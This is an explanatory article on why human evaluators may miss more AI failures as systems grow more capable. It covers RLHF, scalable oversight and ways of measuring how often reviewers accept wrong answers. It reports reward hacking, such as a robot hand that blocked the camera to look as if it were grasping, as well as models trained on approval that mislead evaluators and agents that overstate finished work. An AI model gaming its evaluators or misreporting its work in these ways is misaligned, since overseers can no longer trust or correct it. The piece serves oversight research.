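# Human evaluators' declining ability to see AI failures as capability grows

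## The argument that checking falls behind capability

Human oversight of an AI system means that people judge what the system produces and act on that judgement by correcting the output, retraining the system or refusing to release it. The people who judge are called evaluators, and they include contractors who rate chatbot answers and engineers who review code that a model wrote. Oversight works only where evaluators can tell good work from bad. Since the mid-2010s, a number of researchers in AI safety, the field that studies how AI systems go wrong, have argued that evaluators become less able to do this as systems improve. They argue that more of the work becomes too hard or too plentiful to judge, and that the remaining failures are concentrated in that work.

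The argument starts from the fact that people can rarely specify exactly what they want from a complicated piece of work, so they measure a proxy instead, such as exam marks for learning or approval for correctness. A proxy works well enough when nobody tries very hard to maximise it. But training adjusts a machine learning system over thousands or millions of trials towards whatever scores best, so if some way of scoring well misses the point, training is likely to find it. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) calls this reward hacking and gives the example of an imaginary office-cleaning robot that is rewarded when it finds no mess. The robot could earn its reward by cleaning the office, but also by switching off its own vision or covering the mess with something it can't see through.

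### Training on human ratings

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and reward. A system acts, receives a number, and changes to receive higher ones. A video game's score can serve as the number, but nobody knows how to write a formula for a task like cleaning a table. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, had people compare examples instead. A person watched two one- or two-second clips of the system's behaviour and picked the better one, called it a tie, or declined to judge the pair. A separate model, the reward model, learned to predict those choices. The system then trained on the reward model's scores, which took very little effort to produce, while the person kept supplying new comparisons. The general method is now called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

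The link between choices and scores is a short formula. Write R(A) for the sum of the reward model's scores over clip A. The predicted probability that the person prefers A to B is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{R(A)}}{e^{R(A)} + e^{R(B)}}$$

If the two clips have equal totals, the predicted chance that a person picks clip A is 50%, and if clip A leads by 2, it is about 88%. Fitting the reward model adjusts its scores to make the choices people made as probable as possible.

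This took very little human time. Contractors needed three to five seconds per comparison, and people gave feedback on less than 1% of the system's interactions with its environment. On a set of simulated robotics tasks, training on 700 comparisons nearly matched training on the true reward. A simulated robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour. *Learning from human preferences* (2017), OpenAI's post on the same work, describes the backflip as "simple to judge but challenging to specify", and the method is attractive because it suits tasks like this. Staff who spent two hours writing a reward formula for the backflip by hand got a clumsier flip.

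The same post also describes the method's best-known failure. A robot that was supposed to grasp an object learned instead to place its manipulator between the camera and the object, so that it seemed on video to be grasping it. Evaluators saw a flat picture without depth, so a clip in which the hand covered the object looked like success and they preferred it. The reward model learned to score such clips highly, and training strengthened the motion that produced them. Nothing in the process checked whether the hand was holding anything. OpenAI fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easy to judge. The post gives this one case and no rate, so it shows that this failure can happen and how, but not how often.

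In the 2017 experiments, Christiano and colleagues assumed that evaluators answer at random 10% of the time. Random errors average out as comparisons accumulate. The error over the robot hand was different, because anyone watching from that camera would tend to make the same mistake, and further ratings from the same angle would only have confirmed it. The timing of feedback also mattered. When the reward model learned only from comparisons gathered at the start of training, a system playing the video game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points without ever trying to score, and kept up the same rally forever. Christiano and colleagues fixed this by continuing to collect comparisons as the behaviour changed. So human feedback does correct a bad proxy, provided that the fault is visible in the clips.

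Chatbot developers later adopted the method, using pairs of written answers instead of video clips. Human approval now stands in for correctness, and several groups have since run experiments to test whether chatbots, like the robot hand, learn to win approval without doing the task correctly.

### Too few hours, or too little skill

Anybody could have caught the robot hand's failure with a better camera angle. Other failures are harder to catch for two reasons, which the literature groups under the term "scalable oversight".

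Amodei and colleagues introduced scalable oversight as a problem of expense. The designer knows what a good result is, or can ask somebody who knows, but asking is too expensive to do often. Their example is a cleaning robot that should throw out stray candy wrappers but set aside stray mobile phones. Asking people whether they have lost anything would settle the doubtful cases, but the robot can't ask about every scrap on the floor, so it has to behave well with few answers. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, use the term for supervising systems "that potentially outperform us on most skills relevant to the task at hand". Asking more often doesn't solve that problem, because the person asked may not know the answer either. The survey *AI Alignment* (2023) covers both difficulties, the expense of frequent checking and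 the complexity of what has to be checked, and gives book summaries, long programs and weather forecasts as hard cases.

Whether reviewers will run short of time or understanding first is an empirical question. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, expect time to run short first. They cite reports from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google that AI now writes 75% or more of those companies' new code, and they argue that reviewers may have more code than they can check long before the code becomes too hard for experts to understand. They also know of no documented case in which a leading developer uses the scalable oversight methods from the research literature in production.

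To judge a system, evaluators can combine the shortages of time and skill into one quantity, the checkable share. This is the fraction of the system's outputs that people can judge reliably with the time and skill they have. The unchecked remainder consists of outputs that are too hard to judge and outputs that nobody gets round to reading.

### "You get what you measure"

Paul Christiano, first author of the 2017 experiments, extended the worry from single systems to whole societies in *What failure looks like* (2019), a post on the forum LessWrong. The post describes what might happen if people fail to solve intent alignment, roughly the problem of building AI systems that try to do what their users want. In the comments, he wrote that his median outcome was that people solve it well enough to avoid catastrophe.

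Part I of the post, "You get what you measure", opens with a voter called Bob. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many persuasion strategies and keep those that work, or build a model of Bob and search it for whatever will move him. Someone who wants to help Bob work out whether he *should* vote for Alice can't proceed in this way. The result that matters is whether Alice's election would help bring about the kind of society Bob wants, and no quick signal reports that. It takes an understanding of what one is doing and why it should turn out well. Christiano offers five pairs of goals with the same structure:

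| Easy to measure | Hard to measure |
|---|---|
| Persuading someone | Helping them find out what is true |
| Making someone feel less uncertain | Adding to their knowledge of the world |
| Raising reported life satisfaction | Helping someone live a good life |
| Lowering the number of reported crimes | Preventing crime |
| Increasing wealth on paper | Increasing real control over resources |

The goals in the left-hand column were always easier to pursue. Christiano argues that machine learning widens the difference, because it lets people try an enormous number of strategies and search vast spaces of possible actions. That kind of search needs quick feedback in the form of a score, which the left-hand goals provide. A tenfold improvement in search would therefore help someone reduce reported crimes much more than it would help them reduce actual crime. This adds to an existing pressure,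 since institutions have long favoured goals they can count. In *Clarifying “What failure looks like”*, a follow-up to the post, Clarke (2020) mentions CompStat, the New York police's system of crime statistics, where people tampered with the figures and were eventually found out. He doubts that anyone would catch the same tampering so readily inside a machine-learning system, because its workings are harder to read.

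In Christiano's account, people gradually lose the ability to notice failures. At first they see that a proxy has gone wrong, improve it, and add rules against the worst abuses. As the system grows more complicated, these repairs become too hard for unaided human reasoning, so people hand them over to trial and error as well, which again needs something easy to measure. By this stage, pursuing the proxies affects what people perceive. Police forces that began by reducing complaints end up creating a false sense of security and hiding their failures, and advisers persuade investors that their money is having an effect. People really do get richer for a while, so well-informed observers can reasonably disagree about whether things have gone wrong, and there may never be a moment when everyone agrees that they have.

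When challenged in the comments about whether such systems would simply kill people, Christiano replied that developers could probably prevent this by straightforward means, such as training for behaviour that leads to videos people rate as acceptable. He worried that by the time things had gone badly wrong, the videos would "still look fine", and that the problems would lie in facts too complicated for people to follow. The robot hand also looked fine on video, but adding white lines to the scene helped evaluators see the failure, and no one knows of a similar fix for the failures Christiano describes.

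Clarke found the post thin on a separate question, how likely the story is to end in permanent loss of control. Some of the reasons he supplies for that outcome, such as competition between firms and the lobbying of regulators, would hold back a remedy even where some people saw the problem clearly, so they don't bear on evaluators' ability to see failures.

### Four claims

Nobody can test Part I as a whole because it is a story, but it contains four claims that people can test on real systems.

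1. The checkable share shrinks as capability grows. Stronger systems take on work that needs more skill and more time to judge, and they produce more of it. Critics dispute this from the outset, since checking an answer is often easier than finding one.
2. Training removes the failures that people see, and leaves or strengthens the others. Evaluators mark down what they recognise as wrong. A wrong output that they take for a right one earns the same reward as a right one.
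3. Help from AI may not make up the difference. A second system can point evaluators to errors they would have missed, but somebody has to judge the helper as well, and the help has to improve as fast as the systems it is meant to check.
4. Iteration then stops correcting the system. Iteration means releasing or testing a system, seeing what goes wrong, correcting it and trying again. If the faults that matter no longer show, the cycle goes on turning and corrects only the faults that do.

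The claims depend on one another. If AI help makes up the difference, the fourth claim is much weaker, even if unaided evaluators fall behind. If what a system learns from its visible mistakes carries over to the invisible ones, the second claim fails, and a small checkable share is much less alarming.

A made-up example shows why the problems described in the first two claims are worse together than apart. Suppose that two systems each produce 1,000 outputs, and that 100 of each system's outputs are wrong before training. Training on evaluators' judgements removes nine in ten of the errors that people can recognise and none of the others.

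| | Outputs people can judge | Errors left among them | Outputs people can't judge | Errors among them | Error rate people measure | True error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older system | 800 | 8 | 200 | 20 | 1% | 2.8% |
| Newer system | 500 | 5 | 500 | 50 | 1% | 5.5% |

The true error rate has nearly doubled, but the measured rate has stayed the same. An organisation that tracked only the measured rate would conclude that the newer system was as reliable as the older one, and would probably give it more work.

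None of this requires a system that intends to deceive. The robot in the 2017 experiment need not have had any concept of an evaluator, or of a person watching through the camera. Training kept the motions that scored higher, and selection by a flawed score is enough to produce outputs that look better than they are. Part II of Christiano's post deals with systems that seek influence and behave well in tests to get it. Such systems would make each of the four claims harder to test, but the claims can be true without them.

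### The order of the steps

Suppose a company has handed part of its programming to an AI agent and wants to know whether its engineers can still see the agent's failures. It would first sort the agent's outputs by how long their failures take to find. An engineer can find out in a minute whether a script that converts one file format into another works, but a redesign of the company's database may look sensible for a year before its faults appear.

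Next the company would test its own sorting, because engineers' confidence that they can judge a piece of work is poor evidence that they can. It would give them work that somebody has already checked by a more reliable method and measure the false acceptance rate, which is the fraction of incorrect pieces they accept. If the agent's developer trained it on human approval, the company would also want the rate for a version from before that training, because the training may have made the agent more convincing without making it more correct.

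Searching the unchecked remainder is worthwhile only after that. The search takes more expensive methods than ordinary review, so it can cover only a sample. The company then gives its engineers AI tools for reviewing and measures false acceptance again, with and without the tools. It has to repeat that comparison whenever it adopts a stronger agent, because the tools may no longer be good enough. It also has to count reviewers' hours, since even a reviewer able to catch an error will miss it in code that no one opens. With those results, the company can decide whether to keep releasing work and repairing what breaks, as most software firms do, or whether the agent has reached tasks where a fault would not be noticed in time.

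## Sorting an AI system's outputs by whether people can check them

A company that has given programming work to an AI agent first has to decide which of the agent's outputs its engineers can judge. For each kind of output, it can ask whether there is an agreed test of success, whether experts who judge it separately reach the same verdict, how long a proper check takes, and when an error would show if nobody checked.

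An agreed test is one that people can settle on before they see the answer. A file-conversion script passes if the new files open and hold the same data as the old ones. A summary of customer complaints has no such test, since its quality depends on who reads it and what they have to decide. Agreement between experts can partly replace a test. Two editors will often agree that a paragraph is muddled even though neither could write down the rule it breaks. They have to judge separately, because one editor's opinion easily sways the other's.

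The relevant time is how long a check needs, which may be much longer than reviewers spend on it. The other criteria matter more when an error would take longer to show. A broken conversion script fails on the first file, so people find the error through ordinary use. If a flawed database redesign can look sensible for a year, the review before it goes live is the company's only early chance to find the fault.

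The table gives rough answers for five kinds of output. They are illustrations, not measurements.

| Output | Agreed test? | Do experts agree? | Time to check | When an error shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Script that converts files | Yes | Yes | A minute | On first use |
| Label saying that a photo contains a bus | No written rule | Yes | A second | As soon as anyone looks |
| Long mathematical proof | Yes | Yes | Weeks or months | When someone reads it closely |
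| Redesign of a company's database | In part | Sometimes | Days | Months or years later |
| Conclusion about what a research paper implies | No | Often not | Hours or days | When later research contradicts it, if ever |

Whether people can check an output depends on more than whether there is a precise rule for correctness. Mathematicians agree on what counts as a proof, but a company with only an afternoon can't check a long one. A child can check whether a picture labeled "bus" shows a bus, even though nobody can write down a complete rule for what a bus looks like.

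### Crisp and fuzzy tasks

Jan Leike, a co-author of the 2017 experiments with human feedback, drew a distinction in *Crisp and fuzzy tasks* (2024) that covers the questions about tests and expert agreement. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK government's AI Security Institute, uses that distinction and adds another. It examines whether AI agents could safely do alignment research, the work of getting AI systems to do what people intend.

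Tasks lie on a scale from crisp to fuzzy. Crisp tasks have clear criteria, which means success is verifiable and experts reliably agree on the right answer. Bowkis and colleagues give proving a mathematical result and writing the code for an experiment as examples. With fuzzy tasks, it is harder to specify what makes an output good, and reasonable experts may disagree. Their examples include identifying objects in images and deciding what a research paper implies.

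People can supervise one of those two fuzzy tasks much better than the other, so Bowkis and colleagues also separate tasks that are easy to supervise from tasks that are hard. The bus label is easy to supervise. A task is hard to supervise when people's judgements of whether its outputs are correct are systematically flawed.

Systematic flaws are worse than random ones because, as the robot hand showed, evaluators who share a mistake confirm one another. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of the luminiferous aether, a medium that nineteenth-century physicists widely believed light travelled through, although supporting evidence was lacking. Physicists gave the idea up only after Michelson and Morley's experiments in 1887 and Einstein's special theory of relativity in 1905. A panel of physicists in 1870 would have agreed with one another about the aether. Disagreement between experts is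 therefore good evidence that people can't judge a kind of output reliably, but agreement is much weaker evidence that they can.

The distinction also affects how much an evaluator should infer from an AI system's successes. Bowkis and colleagues argue that language models' skill at writing doesn't show that they will do well at other fuzzy tasks, because writing is fuzzy but easy to supervise. Readers can judge prose reliably, so developers could train for good writing directly, which they can't do for conclusions that readers are bad at judging.

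Sorting whole tasks is often too coarse, because crisp tasks contain fuzzy decisions. In automated red teaming, one AI system tries to provoke another into bad behaviour, and an engineer can easily check that the software ran. But the system also has to choose which behaviours to look for, how to build the test situation, and how to interpret and present the results. A reader's reply to Leike's *Alignment is not solved* (2026) makes the same point about programming. A model that writes a new codebase decides throughout the work how to structure it, what to plot and which patterns to flag as interesting, and the reader doubts that double-checking all these decisions is practical. An engineer who runs the tests learns that the code works but very little about those choices, so the company should record which decisions its tests cover.

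The checkable share of an AI system's outputs can shrink as people delegate more, even if no single task becomes harder, because people hand over work that they used to do themselves and that nobody could easily check. Bowkis and colleagues sketch an early stage of automated research in which agents run experiments while people set the targets and interpret the results. In a later stage, agents also propose new research methods and new measures of success, and increasingly write the overall safety assessments. People's role is then similar to that of a research funder, who evaluates work done by others.

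### Three kinds of research

Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), sorts research by how people evaluate it. In what he calls "number-go-up" work, the main question is whether a clear numerical measure improved, such as a model's score on a mathematics test after a new training recipe that is supposed to raise it. In normal science, evaluators ask whether a result is interesting, whether a hypothesis fits the data and what new predictions it makes. This category includes most of physics and biology, as well as experiments on whether a certain kind of training makes a model lie less often. Carlsmith also includes mathematics because its methods of checking are strong and well established. Neither experiment nor formal proof can settle conceptual research, so people have to evaluate it by thinking about it. Whether a model that behaves well in tests would still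 do so once it was powerful enough to ignore its testers is a conceptual question, at least until someone can test it safely.

Carlsmith thinks humanity has a good record in normal science and a much weaker one in conceptual fields such as philosophy and futurism. Much of alignment research looks to him like normal science, so he is fairly hopeful that people can evaluate it. AI systems could then do much of that research, including work on better ways to evaluate conceptual alignment research.

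Bowkis and colleagues are more doubtful than Carlsmith, and they differ over whether an experiment includes the conclusions people draw from it. Testing whether training made a model lie less in the laboratory is normal science. But people usually run the experiment to learn whether a later, stronger model will be honest in use, which they can't observe safely. Every step from the laboratory result to that conclusion is a fuzzy judgement. If those steps are short, most of the research stays checkable, as Carlsmith hopes. If most of what people need to know depends on those steps, experiments will be easy to check but their importance will remain hard to judge.

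People can also move work from fuzzy towards crisp by inventing a way to measure it. Leike lists several cases where Anthropic, his current employer, or the wider field has done this. To measure how well a production model behaves, one AI agent puts it into difficult situations, such as an imminent shutdown, and a second model grades what it does. Leike calls this very imperfect but the best measure available. For other areas, he suggests writing a marking scheme, training against it and revising it until it is hard to cheat. Each new measure is a proxy, so its usefulness depends on people being able to check the outputs from time to time and see whether it still fits. Leike grants that this will become difficult once people no longer understand what a model is doing. He also reports that Anthropic made little progress on hard fuzzy tasks in 2025, although a good part of its scalable oversight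 research that year went into them.

### An invented example

In a hypothetical example, two systems each produce 1,000 outputs. Engineers can check 800 of the older system's outputs and find 90% of the errors in those. The newer system makes fewer errors, but its tasks are harder, so engineers can check only 400 of its outputs and find only 60% of the errors in those.

| | Older system | Newer system |
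|---|---|---|
| Outputs people can check | 800 | 400 |
| Wrong among them | 80 | 10 |
| Wrong and caught | 72 | 6 |
| Wrong and missed | 8 | 4 |
| Outputs people can't check | 200 | 600 |
| Wrong among them | 20 | 30 |
| **All wrong outputs** | **100** | **40** |
| **Wrong outputs nobody sees** | **28** | **34** |

The newer system makes 60% fewer errors. But if engineers correct every error they catch, 34 wrong outputs reach users, up from 28. Because the engineers find 6 errors instead of 72, they could easily believe that the system has become 12 times as reliable, when it is 2.5 times as reliable.

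The unseen errors follow from a short formula. Let C be the number of checkable outputs, e the error rate among them and d the fraction of those errors that engineers catch. Let U be the number of uncheckable outputs and f the error rate among those. Then

$$\text{unseen errors} = C \times e \times (1-d) + U \times f$$

For the newer system this gives 400 × 0.025 × 0.4 + 600 × 0.05 = 34 undetected errors. Of these, 30 come from the uncheckable outputs, whose number has tripled while their error rate has only halved, from 10% to 5%. The fall in the engineers' catch rate makes little difference. If they still caught 90%, the total would be 31, still more than before.

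The result reverses if the error rate among uncheckable outputs falls below 4%, because unseen errors then drop below the original 28. If that rate has improved as much as the error rate people can see, to 2.5%, unseen errors drop to 19. The result also reverses if engineers can check more of the work. With the error and catch rates unchanged, the newer system has fewer unseen errors than the older one as long as fewer than 450 of its outputs are uncheckable.

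The case for concern depends mainly on whether improvement in work people can check carries over to work they can't. *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026), from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, contains some evidence that it carries over incompletely. The essay describes systems that oversell their work, leave out problems and stop early while claiming to have finished, mostly on larger and more difficult tasks. It draws on its author's experience and provides no rate for the company to use in the formula.

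The table also makes the checkable column look better than it is. If engineers miss four errors in ten, it is doubtful that they judge those outputs reliably, and a strict sorter would move some of the 400 into the unchecked remainder. The company can't know that from the four questions alone, so it has to measure what its engineers miss.

### Whether checking is easier than doing

The example assumed that a stronger system does more work that people can't check. That assumption may be wrong, because checking work is usually much easier than producing it. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, Wei gives the case of sudoku, which takes many attempts to solve and almost no effort to check.

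Leike made the principle that checking work is easier than doing it one of five grounds for optimism in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022), written when he was at OpenAI. Spectators can tell who is winning a match they could never play in. Buyers can compare smartphones they couldn't build. Managers judge employees in a small fraction of the time it takes to do the job. The formal version in computer science is NP, the class of problems for which a proposed solution is quick to check. Most researchers believe that many of these problems can't be solved quickly.

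Leike's best evidence comes from academic reviewing, which he admits is notoriously difficult. A paper for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, takes perhaps 1,000 hours or more to write, while four reviews of three hours each take 12 hours. When separate committees judged the same papers, they agreed on whether to accept or reject them 77% of the time. NeurIPS accepts roughly a quarter of submissions, and two committees that each accepted a quarter at random would agree 62.5% of the time, because both would reject most papers. The reviewers therefore did better than chance in about one hundredth of the time it took to write the papers, but their agreement doesn't establish that they were right. Leike claims only that reviewers can evaluate whether a paper is good enough for NeurIPS, leaving aside whether NeurIPS papers advance knowledge.

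The argument from NP has a gap. NP contains only problems whose solutions are quick to check, so the conjecture doesn't cover other problems, some of which are easy to do and hard to check. Anybody can write a program that eventually stops running, but no general procedure can determine, for every program, whether it will stop. Everyday experience may mislead people in a similar way, because they tend to delegate the jobs whose results they can judge. Reviewing papers also looks easy partly because reviewers face few consequences for missing flaws.

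One reply is that a customer doesn't need to judge every possible program. If a contractor delivers one that is too tangled to check, the customer can reject it and ask for one that obviously stops. Confirming a fault is also much easier than finding it. Entries to the Underhanded C Contest, in which programmers compete to hide bad behaviour in innocent-looking code, tend to be easy to follow once somebody points out the trick. If that holds generally, an evaluator needs only a helper that can point out faults.

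Sending work back deals with outputs that look doubtful, but not with outputs that look obviously right and are wrong, which a system trained for approval may come to produce. Confirming each reported fault doesn't show whether there are others, and the company has to know that before it installs the software. In the contest, nobody's collection of examples would include faults that people could not recognise even with help. That objection is difficult to answer completely, though people can look for intermediate cases, such as faults that take an expert ten or a hundred hours to confirm.

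Leike names exceptions of his own, where checking something is harder than producing it. Signing one's name is easier than telling whether a squiggle is a real signature. Encrypting a picture of a dog is easy, but telling that a block of encrypted data contains one is very hard. He also warns that outputs designed to deceive may be much harder to judge than ordinary ones. For example, someone who controls only the random numbers used in training can plant a hidden weakness in a model, and an evaluator who doesn't know this is possible will approve the training code. Code that is too dangerous to run before review may be harder to check than to rewrite from scratch.

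Both sides are mostly arguing about whether checking is easier than doing, but the claim that the checkable share shrinks is about how hard checking is in absolute terms. Checking can remain far easier than doing even as both come to take more time than people have. At the NeurIPS ratio of 12 hours to 1,000, work that would take a person 20,000 hours, or about ten years, needs 240 hours of review. That is six weeks of full-time work, which no customer would spend reviewing a routine purchase. People can also lack the skill to check. A comment on the LessWrong post *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* gives the example of a person who asks an AI system to design a fusion power generator. The person may not understand their own requirements well enough to ask the right questions about the design, let alone judge the answers.

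Checking software can be easier or harder than writing it. Wei's other example is a website like Instagram, which took a team of engineers years to build but which almost anyone can quickly check by using it. According to *The Verification Horizon* (2026), a paper on training coding agents, checking solutions is now harder than producing them, since every automatic check is only a proxy for what people want. These claims are compatible because they concern different properties. A user can tell in minutes that a site loads and that photos appear, but not that it keeps private messages private or that another engineer will be able to change the code next year.

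One commenter on *A minimal viable product for alignment*, Leike's earlier proposal to have AI systems do alignment research, made a related objection, arguing that evaluation loses its advantage once systems optimise for reviewers' approval. The reply was that nobody knows how large this effect is for alignment research. Leike accepts that developers can over-optimise any measure but thinks many measures stay useful for a while first. He expects models to learn to fool their evaluators "at some point".

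### Why the checkers might fall behind

Leike's hopes rest on evaluators who have AI help, which raises the question of why the helpers should be any worse than the systems they check. Suppose a single model both proposes plans and answers people's questions about what a plan would lead to. Both jobs draw on the same training data and internal knowledge, so whatever lets the model devise a cleverer plan should also help it judge one. Anyone who expects planning to improve faster than supervising has to explain what the model learns that helps it plan but not supervise.

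Nobody can carry out dangerous plans to teach a supervisor what they lead to, so its judgement of them has to carry over from milder plans. This doesn't explain why only the supervisor would fail, because the planner hasn't practised dangerous plans either. A possible explanation for the difference is that a planner in use keeps notes, consults tools and picks up knowledge that wasn't in its training. Developers can give the supervisor the same notes, but they may not be able to give it a way to understand them.

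A narrower worry, which is harder to dismiss, is that a model might use some knowledge when it plans but not when it answers questions. OpenAI tried to measure something close to this by comparing the flaws a model could detect in its own answers with the flaws it pointed out when asked. Leike describes the difference as surprisingly small and says attempts to produce a clearer case of the problem failed. He also found it worrying that the difference didn't shrink as models grew. The experiment used 2022 models on tasks people could judge, so it doesn't settle what happens on tasks people can't judge.

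*Critiquing "What failure looks like"*, a LessWrong reply to Christiano's story of societies that pursue what they can measure, offers a more reassuring example from history. In the late 1940s the mathematician George Dantzig invented the simplex algorithm, a practical and widely used method for finding the best solution to a large class of problems. He later applied it to his own diet and told his wife to feed him whatever the computer recommended. It recommended 500 gallons of vinegar. He removed vinegar from the list of foods, and the next answer included 200 bouillon cubes a day. After a few more attempts he gave up and ate sensibly, so his sudden gain in the power to optimise did not make him obey a bad measure.

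However, Dantzig could see the fault before eating, so the story shows people handling a checkable failure well. A diet that looked ordinary but lacked one vitamin would be closer to what Christiano fears, because Dantzig would have kept eating it until he fell ill.

### Where the tests run out

Testing organisations have met this difficulty in their own work. METR, a research group, measures the length of task that an AI system can complete half the time, based on how many hours the task takes a skilled person. Only 5 of the 228 tasks in its suite take 16 hours or longer, and in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) METR warns that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. METR knows how to score these tasks, so it is running short of tests even for work with fairly clear criteria. This gives limited support to the claim that checking falls behind capability,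 because it shows that long tests are scarce, but an expert with a free fortnight might still judge a single long piece of work well.

A shortage of tests for fuzzy work affects the scores that developers publish. *Benchmarking real work*, another LessWrong post, argues that test designers favour tasks that are easy to grade, and that on many of these a system can also improve step by step against a score. Such tasks make good training material, so models are especially strong at them and the results overstate what models can do elsewhere. The evidence is anecdotal reports that models seem to do worse when people grade the work by hand. One remedy is to ask the people who maintain a piece of software whether they would accept an AI system's change to it, which takes much more of their time than an automatic test. Until someone does that for the company's agent, its published scores mostly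 measure the error rate in work that is easy to check, which, as the invented example shows, can be a poor guide to the error rate in other work.

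## Measuring how often evaluators accept wrong answers

The company measures its engineers' false acceptance rate by comparing their verdicts with gold labels, which are verdicts from a more reliable check. If engineers approve 15 of the 50 faulty scripts they review, the rate is 30%.

### Running the test

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether RLHF makes wrong answers more convincing, using a design that the company could copy. They chose two kinds of task with trustworthy labels. For questions about long passages, three to five readers without a time limit had already picked the right answer. The programming problems came with an average of 34 tests, also written without a time limit.

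The company has a cheaper source of data in its own records, which include changes that engineers approved and that later broke something. The records leave out faults that nobody has noticed yet, which may be the hardest to see, so a false acceptance rate calculated from the records is probably too low.

Evaluators shouldn't see the same question twice, since they may judge it better the second time. They also shouldn't know which model wrote an output, because a model's reputation can sway them. Removing the model's name isn't enough to hide it, because evaluators may recognize the writing. Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues (2023), in *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?*, showed 12 programmers pairs of answers, one written by a person and one by ChatGPT, to questions from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. Both answers had the same fonts and formatting, but the programmers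 identified ChatGPT's about 81% of the time, mostly by its language and length.

Evaluators should get the same time and pay whichever model's output they are judging. Wen and colleagues allowed three minutes for a reading question and ten for a program, and paid more for correct verdicts to encourage careful checking. Evaluators also rated their confidence that the output was correct, from 0% to 100% in steps of 25. Only ratings above 50% counted as acceptance, so an unsure evaluator counted as rejecting the output. This underestimates how often wrong answers are accepted in ordinary work if engineers there let things through when they are unsure.

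How evaluators are paid can distort the confidence they report. For programs, Wen and colleagues paid $9 for a correct verdict with full confidence and $4 for a correct one at 75%. A wrong verdict earned $1 at full confidence and $2 at 75%, and answering "unsure" earned $2. An evaluator who thinks the odds are even would therefore earn an average of $5 by claiming certainty, $3 by claiming 75% and $2 by answering "unsure". Wen and colleagues wanted to discourage noncommittal answers, and they warn readers not to treat the confidence figures as true probabilities. A company that wants honest figures should use a proper scoring rule, under which people earn most on average by stating the probability they believe. One such rule deducts a share of the bonus equal to the square of the error. Someone who gives an output an 80% chance of being correct loses 4% of the bonus if it is correct and 64%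 if it isn't.

Honest confidence ratings are worth paying for because the company could use them to choose which verdicts to recheck, but they may not help much. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), people judged whether claims were true, some with retrieved texts and some with a model's explanations. People given either kind of help were, on average, more than 60% confident in their wrong verdicts.

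### Why approval and accuracy mislead

Two simpler figures use every verdict. The approval rate is the share of all outputs that evaluators accept, and accuracy is the share of all verdicts that match the gold label. The error rate is one minus accuracy, so it adds no information. In this invented example, evaluators judge 200 outputs from each of two models.

| | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
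| Correct outputs | 100 | 160 |
| Correct and accepted | 90 | 144 |
| Wrong outputs | 100 | 40 |
| Wrong and accepted | 30 | 24 |
| Approval rate | 60% | 84% |
| Evaluators' accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| **False acceptance rate** | **30%** | **60%** |
| Wrong share of accepted outputs | 25% | 14% |

Approval has risen and accuracy hasn't moved, so neither figure gives any sign that evaluators now miss twice as large a share of the errors. Accuracy can hide this because it averages two abilities. Let c be the share of outputs that are correct, r the fraction of correct outputs that evaluators reject, and f the false acceptance rate. Then

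$$\text{accuracy} = c(1-r) + (1-c)(1-f)$$

When nearly all outputs are correct, evaluators' overall accuracy depends little on how many errors they catch. If 95% of outputs are correct and evaluators reject 10% of those, their accuracy is 89% when they catch 70% of the errors and 85.5% when they catch none.

The last row of the table shows that a smaller share of the newer model's accepted outputs are wrong, so its users are better off for now. But that depends on the model making few errors, because the engineers now miss most of them. If the company gave the newer model harder work, half of it came out wrong, and false acceptance stayed at 60%, then 40% of the accepted outputs would be wrong. The company therefore needs the share of accepted outputs that are wrong to know what reaches users today, and the false acceptance rate to know how far it can rely on review when the work changes.

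### Choices that bias the result

A short time limit raises the false acceptance rate, while a generous one leads to an underestimate of the rate on busy days. The company should first set the limit to the time its reviewers normally spend, then allow several times as long on a random part of the sample. If the extra time removes most of the errors, the reviewers needed more time. If it removes few, they probably lack the skill to catch the errors, and hiring more reviewers with the same skills won't help.

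Letting people choose their own time doesn't show whether extra time helps them. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, the correlation between time and accuracy was only 0.099. Among people who had only the model's explanation, it was −0.54, so accuracy fell as time rose. People probably slow down when a claim is hard, which would hide any benefit from the extra time.

The choice of evaluators also matters. Volunteers from a recruitment website will probably miss more errors than specialists, and a panel of the company's best engineers will miss fewer than its ordinary reviewers. But experience is a less reliable safeguard than it seems. Half of the programmers in the Stack Overflow study blamed their lack of expertise for the errors they missed, but Kabir and colleagues found no significant relation between familiarity with a topic and missing errors. With only 12 participants,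 they could have missed a real relation.

In this study, access to tools also wasn't enough without time to use them. The programmers could search the web, read documentation and run code, though they couldn't look up the question on Stack Overflow or ask ChatGPT. All of them ran at least some code, but they still failed to identify ChatGPT's wrong answers 39% of the time. In 20 minutes, each got through about five questions with two answers apiece, or roughly two minutes an answer. Kabir and colleagues report that people often missed an error when checking meant running code or reading long documentation.

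The company should give its engineers whatever they have in normal work, including the source documents and the existing tests. It should withhold any tests that supply the gold label, because engineers who could run those could get the label without judging the answer themselves.

### Whether the errors are equally hard

Comparing two models introduces another bias, because a stronger model usually solves more questions and the ones it still gets wrong may be harder to judge. Suppose evaluators accept 20% of wrong answers to easy questions and 60% of wrong answers to hard ones, whichever model wrote them. The older model gets 75 easy and 25 hard questions wrong, and evaluators accept 30 of those 100 answers. The newer model gets 10 easy and 30 hard questions wrong, and evaluators accept 20 of those 40. False acceptance rises from 30% to 50%, although evaluators judge each kind of question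 as well as before and the newer model's answers are no more persuasive.

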